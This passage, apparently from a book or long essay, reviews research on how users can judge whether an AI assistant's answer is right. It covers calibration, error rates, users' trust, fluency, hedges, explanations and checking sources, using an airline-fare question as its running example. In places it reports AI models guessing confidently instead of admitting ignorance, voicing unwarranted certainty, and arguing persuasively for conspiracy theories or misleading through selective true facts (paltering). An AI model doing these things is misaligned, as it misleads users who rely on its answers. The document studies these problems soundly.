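Sorting true statements from false ones is hardest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has only been pre-trained to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. They build on Alan Turing's method, which uses the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed.

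A small airline's refund rule is similarly arbitrary and may appear on only a page or two. The 20 per cent calculation doesn't apply to the traveller's question, because that question has only two possible answers. A model with no information about the rule would still be right about half the time, which makes the missing information harder to notice.

A model could avoid guessing by answering from a fixed database, doing sums with a calculator and replying "I don't know" to everything else. Kalai and colleagues think that models still guess after further training because developers tune them to do well on tests that reward guessing. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average, while admitting ignorance scores nothing.

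### Making wrong answers costly

Kalai and colleagues propose stating in each test question how confident the model must be before it answers. If the required confidence is *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The clerk's threshold for speaking, the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, equals *t* under these scores, so answering is worthwhile only if the model's confidence is above *t*. The penalty is 1 point when *t* is 0.5, 3 when it is 0.75 and 9 when it is 0.9, and 9 was also the loss in the clerk's first example.

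Training on scores like these could therefore serve some of the purpose that sanctions serve among people, if the model has a usable estimate of how likely it is to be right. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after pre-training. They add that further training can worsen calibration.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) calls a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers when its confidence is above a stated target and otherwise says it doesn't know. The paper says only that existing models "may or may not" do this. To find out, researchers would have to set several targets and compare how often a model answers and how often it is wrong at each.

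The newer results below come from a test that set no such targets, so they don't show whether later models are behaviourally calibrated. They do show that models seldom abstain when they are wrong, declining to give a definite answer in only 4 per cent of wrong responses.

### Error rates in late 2026

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants that change details like names, word order or layout. Each model tried every question six times, without search or other tools.

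Kelly and colleagues used these attempts to estimate two kinds of accuracy. Single-try accuracy is the share of individual attempts that are right. Consistent accuracy is the share of families in which a model would get all 16 attempts right, four at each of the four questions. The table gives both for five of the models, then breaks down consistent accuracy by kind of question.

| Model | Single try | Consistent | Maths and symbols | Reasoning and language | Spatial | Vision |
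|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 88.9% | 90.1% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 83.7% | 73.1% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 74.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 55.8% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 17.2% | 5.7% | 4.1% |

Small differences between models on a single try become large when a model has to be right every time. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points on consistency. On single tries at the original questions, the 18 models were wrong about 2 per cent of the time in maths and symbol tasks and 17 per cent in vision. The nine most consistent models got every question right in 83 to 97 per cent of the text-only families of questions.

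Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so the scores probably understate how well models do on ordinary easy questions. The scores also don't measure how well an assistant knows an airline's rules, because the questions mostly test perception, counting and following instructions.

The traveller asks only once, so single-try accuracy is closer to what she needs. Consistency matters if she wants to use one success to predict another. Among the 12 most consistent models, failure on one question only weakly predicted failure on its variants, and most question families with any failure had just one troublesome question. This makes it harder to use an assistant like Iizuka's fast clock, because a small change in the question can make an error appear or vanish.

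Some errors, however, recur almost every time the question is asked. GPT-6.2 Astra would get 97.9 per cent of the questions right at least once in four attempts, and 97.5 per cent right all four times. If it gets a question wrong, asking again will therefore seldom produce the right answer. Different models also tend to fail on the same questions. In one family of four spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but rarely failed the other three. Agreement between two assistants is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources.

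Kelly and colleagues' figures don't show how much search would help. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier studies in which search reduced hallucinations, but they point out that right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess when the search doesn't settle the question. Search also doesn't prevent every mistake in reasoning or calculation.

### Choosing the right record

Suppose nine-tenths of a test's questions are about well-documented matters, which an assistant gets right 99 per cent of the time, and the rest are about small companies' current rules, which it gets right 60 per cent of the time. Its average score is about 95 per cent. If the traveller is 95 per cent confident in its answer about a small airline's fares, she is badly overconfident, even though the score is accurate.

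Her question belongs to many classes, including questions about travel, questions about airlines' rules and questions about this airline's current bereavement fares. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem. The broadest class may contain thousands of checked answers, but most have little to do with fares. The narrowest class is the most relevant, but she may have seen only three answers in it. Even if all three were right, that is weak evidence of reliability, because an assistant with 70 per cent accuracy gets three in a row right about a third of the time.

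A reasonable approach is to start with the narrowest class that contains a fair number of checked answers, then adjust for anything unusual about the question. The traveller should lower her estimate if the airline is small, if it has recently changed its rules, or if her question differs in one detail from a more common one. In about 8 per cent of the wrong responses that Kelly and colleagues analysed, the model had answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. A model might similarly tell her how people usually claim a bereavement fare when she wants to know about claiming one after the flight.

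She shouldn't judge by how easy the question seems to her. In Kelly and colleagues' study, models tended to do worse on the kinds of question that people did better on, with a correlation of −0.64 between their accuracies. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models often failed at counting objects, which people found easy. In the final test, questions that all four human testers solved were no easier for models than questions that only three solved.

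For a question that depends on looking something up, the traveller can estimate the steps separately. Suppose the assistant finds the airline's current rule 80 per cent of the time, reads it correctly in 97 per cent of those cases, and otherwise has an even chance of being right. Its overall accuracy is

0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.876

or about 88 per cent. Perfect reading would raise this to only 90 per cent, whereas always finding the rule would raise it to 97. A test without search can't tell her how often the assistant finds the right page, which is the larger uncertainty here. If she can see that it did find the page, she can use the 97 per cent figure instead.

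### Learning from one's own experience

Most people have no published reliability figures for the questions they ask, so they judge an assistant by how well it has served them before. This seems to be the kind of evidence Sosa had in mind, but it requires the user to find out whether the earlier answers were true.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In most conditions the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. The adviser's first four answers were all correct, half correct or all wrong, depending on the group. On the fifth question it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant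 switched to its answer.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the second, 128 students did the same task without learning the answers. In both experiments, the fifth question was one the student had felt unsure about.

The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to see the correct answers or not. It also made the adviser's task much harder on the last question, where it had to argue against a correct answer that students had given and were, on average, 95 per cent sure of. Some students saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation. The fourth experiment, with adults recruited online, compared model advisers with human ones, and all participants learned the correct answers.

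The table shows how often participants switched to the model's answer on the last question after a conversation with it.

| Experiment | Saw the correct answers | Adviser right so far | Right half the time | Wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

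Participants learned to rely more on good advisers than on bad ones if they saw the correct answers, but otherwise relied about equally on both. In the third experiment, participants without feedback even relied slightly more on the consistently wrong adviser, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Hints were less persuasive than conversations but showed the same pattern. With feedback, 25 per cent of students followed hints from a source that had always been right and 6 per cent followed hints from one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19 and 16 per cent.

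Feedback didn't always make people cautious enough. In the first experiment, students who had just watched the adviser get four questions wrong rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61 per cent adopted its fifth answer. They had little confidence in their own answers, as would a traveller who doesn't know the fare rules.

People also began by trusting the models. In the first conversations of the fourth experiment, participants who disagreed with a model switched to its answer 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for human advisers. Participants didn't know in advance whether their adviser was a human or an AI, though nearly all who talked to a model later identified it as AI. A good record then helped the models but not the humans. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers tends to start high and fall when people see errors.

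The experiments also give a rough idea of how well people filter answers. In conversations where the model's record couldn't affect the comparison, people who disagreed with it adopted its answer 81 per cent of the time when it was true and 71 per cent when it was false, a likelihood ratio of about 1.14. If the assistant is right 60 per cent of the time, a user who filters this well would be right about 63 per cent of the time when she believed it, far below the 93 per cent in Iizuka's example. People who were less sure of their own answer, and so had more need of advice, were worse at filtering it. Jones and colleagues estimate that people who began 90 per cent confident in their own answer adopted true answers about 17 percentage points more often than false ones, while the difference was only about one point among those who began 50 per cent confident.

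These figures don't apply directly to ordinary use. The models argued for answers the researchers had assigned, whereas an assistant's everyday mistakes are usually unintended. The participants had no money at stake, and five short conversations are very different from months of use. Outside a laboratory, feedback may also be late or ambiguous rather than present or absent. Only students took part in Jones and colleagues' test of withholding feedback. Still, the random assignment in the third experiment gives good reason to think that feedback itself made the difference.

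Long use without feedback can therefore create unjustified confidence. Suppose the traveller has asked an assistant 200 questions and it got 30 wrong, but she discovered only three of the mistakes. She will think it was right 98.5 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 85 per cent. She would do better to count only the answers she later checked or saw tested. If there had been 40 of those and 34 were right, her evidence would support an estimate of about 85 per cent for questions of that kind, and the other 160 answers shouldn't affect it.

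Even a carefully kept record goes out of date when the provider changes the model. On Kelly and colleagues' test, Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 85.7 per cent of single tries and Claude Fable 5.2 on 93.4 per cent. If the traveller's 40 checked answers were about recipes and computer settings, where mistakes are soon noticed, she also can't infer much from them about how often the assistant is right about fares.

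## Reading fluency, confidence and explanations in an answer

Suppose the traveller estimates, from the records she could find, that an assistant like hers is right about airline rules 70 per cent of the time. Its reply is clear and well organised, opens with "Yes, absolutely" and gives two sensible reasons. These features should raise her estimate only if they are more common among right answers than among wrong ones. If they are three times as common, the odds that the answer is right rise from 7:3 to 7:1, and she can be about 88 per cent confident. If they are only 1.1 times as common, her confidence should rise to about 72 per cent.

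She needs both halves of this ratio. Nearly every right answer she has had from an assistant was clear, but that makes clarity a good sign only if a smaller share of the wrong ones were clear. Say she has checked 40 answers and found 34 right and six wrong. If 30 of the right ones and five of the wrong ones sounded confident, the ratio for confidence is (30/34) / (5/6), or about 1.06. If only four of the wrong ones had sounded confident, it would be about 1.32. Six wrong answers are too few to show whether confidence is a good sign, so she would do better to look at experiments that have collected more.

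### Fluency

People usually need some familiarity with a subject to talk about it fluently. A clerk who handles bereavement claims every week knows what the form is called and which documents go with it. A clerk who has never handled one tends to hesitate or get the terms wrong, and hiding this takes skill. If clerks give 80 of every 100 right answers smoothly, and 30 of every 100 wrong ones, a right answer is about 2.7 times as likely to be smooth as a wrong one.

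A language model learns to write from all its training text, hardly any of which concerns this airline, so it can write a fluent sentence about the refund rule whether or not the rule appeared in that text. If 99 of every 100 right answers are fluent and 98 of every 100 wrong ones are too, fluency raises the odds that an answer is right by only about 1%. Clumsiness would be stronger evidence. On the same figures, one in 100 right answers is clumsy and two in 100 wrong ones are, so a clumsy answer's odds of being right are halved. The traveller therefore has reason to doubt a reply that contradicts itself or breaks off, but she can conclude almost nothing from a reply that does neither.

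Readers seem to judge machines the way they have learned to judge people. *Why we believe chatbots*, a review of research on trust, describes users treating politeness, coherence and responsiveness as signs of competence. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that a conversational tone has a similar effect.

Communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands compared fluency directly with accuracy. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* reports that users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. The university attributes this to the fluent language. If that is right, the errors must also have lowered the eloquent system's ratings, since otherwise its style should have put it ahead. So the result shows that good style can make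 up for bad information, not that users ignore accuracy. This is still worrying for a traveller who can see only the style.

Fluency may also make mistakes harder to spot. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators recognised fewer errors in chatbots' answers as the answers became more fluent and plausible. That would weaken the filtering Iizuka describes. Suppose an assistant is right 60 per cent of the time, and fluent prose lowers a reader's filtering ability from 70 to 55 per cent. The share of the answers she believes that are right then falls from 78 to 65 per cent.

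### Getting an answer at all

The traveller might have said "I don't know" if nobody had offered her an answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested this effect in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that people seldom write about online so that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, would answer wrongly, and it almost always did.

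In the first experiment, participants with access to the model could choose whether to ask it each question. They declined to answer 6 per cent of the questions, compared with 36 per cent for participants without access. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers they had saved from it. This time, participants with access declined to answer 3 per cent of the questions and those without declined 44 per cent.

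In the second experiment, participants also rated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. With no money at stake, participants without the model had an average confidence of 29.6 and got 28 per cent of the questions right, so as a group their confidence nearly matched their accuracy. Participants with the model had an average confidence of 75.9 and got 10 per cent right.

Other participants in that experiment gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering was worthwhile only if they were more than 50 per cent sure. People without the model got 33 per cent right, declined 21 per cent and got 46 per cent wrong, which works out at a loss of about 8 cents over six questions. People with the model got 17 per cent right and declined 2 per cent, a loss of about 38 cents. Both groups answered too often, but access to the model made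 the resulting losses much larger.

In the last two experiments, participants saw a reminder of the payments at every question. People with access to the model then declined to answer 7 or 8 per cent of the questions instead of 1 or 2 per cent, and also got more questions right. When they had to request the model's advice, they did so less often. Showing the advice automatically, as search engines now do with their summaries, had little effect on how often people declined.

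The participants didn't know that the advice was nearly always wrong, so they could have been sensibly delegating to what they took to be a reliable tool, though Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the error rate rules this out. Anyone who usually finds assistants right had a reason to follow this one, although few people can have checked how assistants do on the colour of a film turtle. The experiments also don't show what happens when the advice is usually right. They do establish that people treat getting an answer as grounds for having an opinion. These are poor grounds, because models so rarely decline to answer. When Kelly and colleagues tested models on easy questions, 96 per cent of the wrong responses were definite answers. Every right response is also a definite answer, so definite answers were only 1/0.96, or about 1.04, times as common among right responses as among wrong ones.

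### Stated confidence and hedges

Even between people, words such as "possible" and "probably" convey probability only roughly. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17 to 89 per cent, with an average of 42. Hearers take the word to mean a higher probability when it concerns deafness than insomnia, even if the two conditions are equally common, presumably because they expect speakers to soften bad news. People also hedge more when they talk to someone of higher status, so a junior clerk who tells a manager "I think so" may be quite sure.

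Numbers look more exact than words, and hearers tend to prefer them, but speakers round them, so "about 65 per cent" often means a range around that figure. If an assistant reports 87 per cent confidence, the figure looks calculated because it isn't round, but it may only be a number that commonly appears in such sentences.

Ulmer and colleagues examined how five commercial models expressed uncertainty. Calibration errors reached 44 per cent. Words that strengthen or weaken a claim matched the answers' accuracy perfectly in some cases and were negatively correlated with it in others. Where the correlation is negative, "I'm sure" accompanies wrong answers more often than right ones and has a ratio below 1. The wording also depended heavily on the subject and the conversation so far. A hedge about a refund might therefore reflect how people usually write about refunds and have little to do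 with this airline.

Hedges are of little use if a model seldom produces them. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review gave chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the articles. ChatGPT was wrong 67 per cent of the time and hedged in 7.5 per cent of its responses. Even if every hedged response was wrong, a reader who discarded them all would have reduced the error rate only from 67 to 64 per cent. Models make far fewer mistakes now, but discarding hedged answers still leaves errors behind when an assistant makes more errors than it flags.

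A model can also hedge a lot without telling the reader much. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) compared 75 essays by four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 150 that people had published before ChatGPT appeared. Bakhshi distinguishes markers that tie a claim to some evidence, such as "some studies suggest", from "performed hesitancy", which sounds uncertain without identifying what is in doubt. Performed hesitancy was twice as dense in the models' essays as in the human ones. The instructions may explain part of the difference, since they told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty and the human writers had no such instructions. The essays also argued about philosophy and society, where hedging is more natural than in a reply about a deadline.

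Bakhshi's distinction still helps with an answer about fares. "Airline policies can be complex" would be true whether the answer was right or wrong. "I found only the 2024 version of the fare page" identifies a gap, so the traveller can look for the current version. The second sentence is useful to her even if she doesn't know how often this assistant's hedges are justified.

In *Plausibility as Failure*, expressions such as "I am sure" significantly increased people's trust. Hedging has more varied effects. In a student experiment that Aalborg University describes, some participants found a chatbot more honest and human when it admitted uncertainty, while others preferred neutral language.

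The traveller can use an accurate number more directly than a tell-tale sign. If an assistant is well calibrated on questions like hers and reports 70 per cent, she can adopt that figure without a ratio or an estimate of her own. But the figure doesn't help her tell which of the answers marked 70 per cent are right. About 30 in every 100 will be wrong, and they will look like the rest. An earlier study of AI advice by Zhang and colleagues found this pattern. Confidence scores improved the calibration of people's trust but not the accuracy of their decisions.

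### What training does to stated confidence

Ulmer and colleagues list training for helpfulness as one cause of overconfidence. A hedged "yes" about a refund seems less helpful than a plain one, which may partly explain why Kalai and colleagues found that later training can worsen calibration.

Developers can also train for the opposite result. Ulmer and colleagues found 53 relevant papers from 2022 onwards. In many of them, researchers simply ask the model how sure it is. Lin and colleagues had a model state its confidence as a percentage, then trained it further to make the percentages accurate. Mielke and colleagues had a second program predict whether the model would be right, then used the prediction to steer the model towards confident or doubtful wording.

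A scoring rule called the Brier score shows how training could reward honest numbers. Suppose a model states confidence q, and the penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. If such answers are really right with probability p, the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model can't change the last term by changing its stated confidence, so its average penalty is lowest when it states q = p. If its answers are right 60 per cent of the time, the average penalty is 0.24 when it states 60 per cent and about 0.36 when it states 95 per cent. If only the correctness of the answer is scored, the reward is the same in both cases, and the number the model reports depends on ratings of style.

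This works only for questions like those in training. A model could learn to report its confidence accurately in arithmetic, where developers can check millions of answers, and still be overconfident about small airlines. The traveller can't rely on a confident tone without test results for the assistant she is using.

### Explanations

A clerk's explanation can show the traveller why the rule is likely to be what the clerk says, or how the clerk learned it. Assistants offer versions of both. Many models now produce a reasoning trace, a long stretch of working text, before they answer, and products from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users a summary of it. A model can also write an argument for its answer afterwards. Neither the trace nor the argument necessarily matches the computation that led to the answer, and some research has found that models can reach correct answers through traces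 that make no sense to a reader.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether such text helps people who can't work out the answer themselves. They gave high school graduates problems from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each person saw eight problems with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment of whether an answer was right. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions, which differed in what accompanied the answer.

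The table shows how often people accepted right and wrong answers. The ratios and the figures for wrong answers follow from the accuracy measures that Palod and colleagues report.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 1.1 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 1.2 |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 1.3 |
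| The full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 1.4 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 1.4 |

All five ratios are low. Because half the answers were right, people who accepted an answer after reading an argument for it were right only 56 per cent of the time. Jones and colleagues' experiments found a similar ratio of about 1.14.

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They present this conclusion more firmly than their figures support. People who saw the full trace judged the same share of answers correctly as people who saw both sides, 60.4 per cent. The group that saw no explanation had the highest share of wrong answers among those it accepted, 47 per cent. Each percentage in the table is based on fewer than about 100 judgments,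 so a difference of less than about 14 points could easily be chance. Only the increase in the share of right answers people accepted, from 61 per cent to 75 or 76, is that large.

The pattern is still plausible. People who saw one-sided material accepted more answers, both right and wrong. Those who saw both sides accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw nothing, which is what an explanation should achieve. They also did best when they were not confident that they could solve the problem, which is the traveller's position. She can get something similar by asking the assistant for the strongest reasons its "yes" might be wrong. If it replies that some airlines require the application before departure, she knows what to look for in the fare rules.

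An explanation is about as likely to accompany a wrong answer as a right one, because an assistant can supply one for any answer. The contents of the explanation may be better evidence. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. If the reply starts with "yes" and later mentions that the airline accepts only applications made before travel, that contradiction is better evidence about whether the answer is right than orderly reasoning is.

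### Whether true claims persuade better

If true claims were easier to argue for than false ones, being persuaded of a claim would be a sign that it was true. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model told to argue either for or against it, and then rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classified 91 per cent of the theories as false, so the model that argued against a theory was usually right.

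The table shows the average change in belief, in points.

| Model and instructions | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to argue accurately | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When GPT-4o was not instructed to be accurate, it moved people about as far towards falsehood as towards truth. Among the newer models, Gemini was more persuasive when arguing for the truth, while Claude and Grok were slightly more persuasive when arguing against it. The average reader therefore learns very little about whether a claim is true from feeling persuaded by it. Judging the quality of the arguments doesn't help either. In the first two experiments, participants rated the misleading model's arguments higher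 in quality. Across all four experiments, counting only conversations in which the model followed its instructions, overall ratings slightly favoured the model that argued against the theory.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut how much it raised belief in the theories by about two-thirds, but left how much it lowered belief almost unchanged. The share of its claims for the theories that were plainly false fell from 23 to 6 per cent. In about 15 per cent of those conversations, it didn't argue for the theory at all, and often ended up arguing against it once it began to present accurate facts. GPT-5.2 behaved similarly without the instruction. When the researchers asked it to promote a theory, it mostly refused or argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points.

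The instruction didn't remove the effect entirely. A model can mislead by choosing true facts that suggest a false conclusion, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. An answer about fares can mislead in a similar way without any intent to. "This airline offers bereavement fares", "Airlines often accept claims after travel" and "Claims usually have a 90-day limit" could all be true, and a reader would naturally conclude that this airline accepts claims after travel. If it doesn't, checking each sentence separately would not reveal the mistake.

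An instruction to be accurate also can't supply a fact the model lacks. GPT-4o evidently had enough information about chemtrails and moon landings to leave out falsehoods when told to. A model that has confused two airlines' rules would give the wrong one without being dishonest. The traveller can ask for accuracy, but a reply that begins "To be strictly accurate, yes" gives her no more reason to believe it than a plain "yes".

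### Whether people trust too much or too little

Costello and colleagues cite research that finds people are far from gullible. Strong arguments persuade people more than weak ones do, which may be one reason mass persuasion so often fails. People also tend to give others' advice too little weight. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate, when averaging the two estimates would have been more accurate. This is roughly what one would expect if hearers are as vigilant as Sperber and colleagues believe.

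Some of Costello and colleagues' own results fit that picture. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of the people who heard a case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard a case for it. A shift that large was therefore about 2.3 times as likely after a case against the theory, which makes a large change of mind better evidence than a small one. Part of the difference may come from the scale, because average belief began at 55 and had slightly more room to fall than to rise. When the researchers corrected the false claims, belief fell below its starting level. People were also more careful about what they would tell others. Arguments against a theory reduced the share who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points, while arguments for it raised that share by 9 points at most.

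People also make mistakes by trusting too little. In every condition of the examination study, people rejected about a quarter or more of the right answers, and those who saw no explanation rejected 39 per cent. Participants in the Aalborg experiment often trusted Google's top result more than the chatbot even when the two agreed. Machine Learning for Science (2026) describes a medical study in which chatbots alone gave the right answer almost 95 per cent of the time, while people who used them got it less than 35 per cent of the time and did no better than people without a chatbot. That gap may come from distrust, but users may instead have described the problem badly or misunderstood the reply.

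These findings can be reconciled. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, the people who trusted AI most moved further towards both true and false conclusions, and frequent users moved less towards both. The groups differed in how much they believed overall, but neither more trust nor less made people much better at choosing what to believe. If the traveller grew suspicious and rejected half of all answers at random, she would avoid half the errors but also lose half the right answers, and the ones she still accepted would be no more accurate. To do better, she would need signs that distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

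### Weighing several features together

The reply the traveller received is fluent, confident and well argued. She can multiply the ratios for these features only if they occur independently among right answers, and also among wrong ones. Suppose confidence and detail each have a ratio of 1.3. If they are independent, their combined ratio is 1.69, which raises her estimate that the reply is right from 70 per cent to 80. But if training has produced a model whose confident answers are always the detailed ones, she learns no more from seeing both features than from seeing one, and her estimate should rise only to 75 per cent.

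The numbers in the table come from the experiments and tests above, which covered examination problems, easy puzzles and conspiracy theories, so they are only a rough guide for fares.

| Feature of the answer | What it indicates | How strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent, well-organised prose | That the model writes well | Hardly at all; ratio probably close to 1 |
| A definite answer instead of "I don't know" | Very little, since models seldom decline | Hardly at all; about 1.04 on easy questions |
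| "I'm sure" or "absolutely" | Confidence in some models, habit in others | Unknown without tests of that assistant; can be below 1 |
| A percentage | The chance of being right, if the assistant is calibrated on such questions | Strongly if tests confirm this, otherwise weakly |
| A general hedge, such as "policies can be complex" | Mostly style | Hardly at all |
| A hedge that names a gap, such as an out-of-date page | What the user should look up | Worth acting on, whatever its ratio |
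| An argument for the answer | That the model can defend it, right or wrong | Weakly; readers' acceptance had a ratio of about 1.3 |
| Arguments for and against | Where the answer might fail | Slightly better; about 1.4 |
| A contradiction within the answer | That at least one statement in it is wrong | Probably strongly, against the answer |
| The reader's feeling of being persuaded | That the case was well made | Hardly at all on average; about 2.3 for very large changes of mind |

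## Checking the answer and deciding whether to accept it

The wording of a reply seldom shows whether it is right, so the traveller needs evidence from outside the reply. She can open the page the assistant cites, ask the assistant what its answer is based on, ask again in a new conversation, try a different model, or phone the airline. Opening the page takes a minute or two, while the phone call may take an hour. A check is useful if right answers usually pass and wrong ones usually fail, but each of these checks lets some wrong answers through.

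### Opening the cited source

Opening the cited page shows whether the link works, whether the page is about the right airline, whether its rules are still in force, and whether it contains what the assistant attributed to it.

Faults of this kind were common when the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested assistants on news. In their study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers in 14 languages. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that 45 per cent of the responses had significant issues and 31 per cent had sourcing problems. An EBU release (2025) adds that 20 per cent had major accuracy issues. Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76 per cent of its responses, largely because of poor sourcing.

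The study followed a smaller BBC test earlier in 2025, and the assistants had improved somewhat between the two. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, from March 2025, had also judged all eight of the AI search engines it compared to be bad at citing news. The EBU was still quoting the October figures in July 2026, but providers have replaced most of the models since the test, so the figures are a better guide to what can go wrong than to how often it does now. The toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with the study counts as "sourcing problems" not only invented links but also sources that readers can't easily reach and syndicated stories credited to the wrong outlet, which wouldn't matter to a traveller checking a fare rule.

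The page supports the "yes" only if it covers this airline, claims made after travel, and tickets on sale today. A page that offers bereavement fares and mentions a 90-day limit on some other kind of refund doesn't support it, although someone who has just read "yes" may think it does. The page may also be out of date. If the page contradicts the assistant, she may still not know which is right, as in Moffatt's case.

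She could ask the assistant whether the page supports its answer, but models are weak at this. UNESCO and University College London (UCL) tested up to 33 of them for *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report presented in November 2026. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the best models answered between 88 and 96 per cent of textbook-style questions correctly, but scored only 71 to 77 per cent when judging whether a finding supported a scientific claim or counted against it. Fare rules are simpler than climate evidence, so the assistant may do better with them, but they are also short enough for her to read herself.

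### Conversational tone and verification buttons

Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to Reeves (2026) in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*.

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify* (2026), studied whether a conversational tone makes people more trusting, and whether a built-in check can correct this. They registered their design in advance and ran an online experiment with 477 people, who thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person chose one question from a set of samples, got an answer containing false information, and rated how credible the assistant was. The assistant was either more or less conversational, and came with one of four arrangements for checking:

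- no way to check
- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect
- a button that people had to click before they could continue
- a button that people could click if they wanted to

People trusted the more conversational assistant more, even when it made absurd claims, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. Liao and Sundar explain the effect by the "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions. A chatty reply made people less likely to make this assumption. Sundar told McVerry that such replies also seem tailored because they address the user's exact question.

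The warning icon alone didn't reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and those who checked were less likely to accept the false claims. When clicking was optional, nearly half of people clicked.

People who clicked the optional button may have been more doubtful to begin with, which would account for some of the difference. That explanation works less well for the compulsory button, because everyone had to click it. A more serious limitation is that every participant received false information. A button that made people distrust everything would have produced the same result, so the experiment shows that checking makes people more sceptical, but not that it helps them tell right answers from wrong ones. The sample was also fairly small, with about 60 people in each of the eight combinations of tone and button.

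Yazan (2026) studied people who had both a chatbot and a web search available. Whether they checked the chatbot's answer depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, not on the features of the answer. Some checked regardless, while others trusted the chatbot by default. A warm style led people to agree with the chatbot more when it was wrong. The traveller can guard against this by deciding, before she reads the reply, whether to check it, based on how serious a mistake would be for her.

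### Asking the assistant for its grounds

If the reply contains no link, she can ask, "Which page states this, and what is the exact wording about claims after travel?" This may reveal that the answer has no source. If the assistant quotes a passage, she can look for it on the airline's website. Until she finds it there, she has little reason to rely on it, because a model can invent a quotation as easily as a link.

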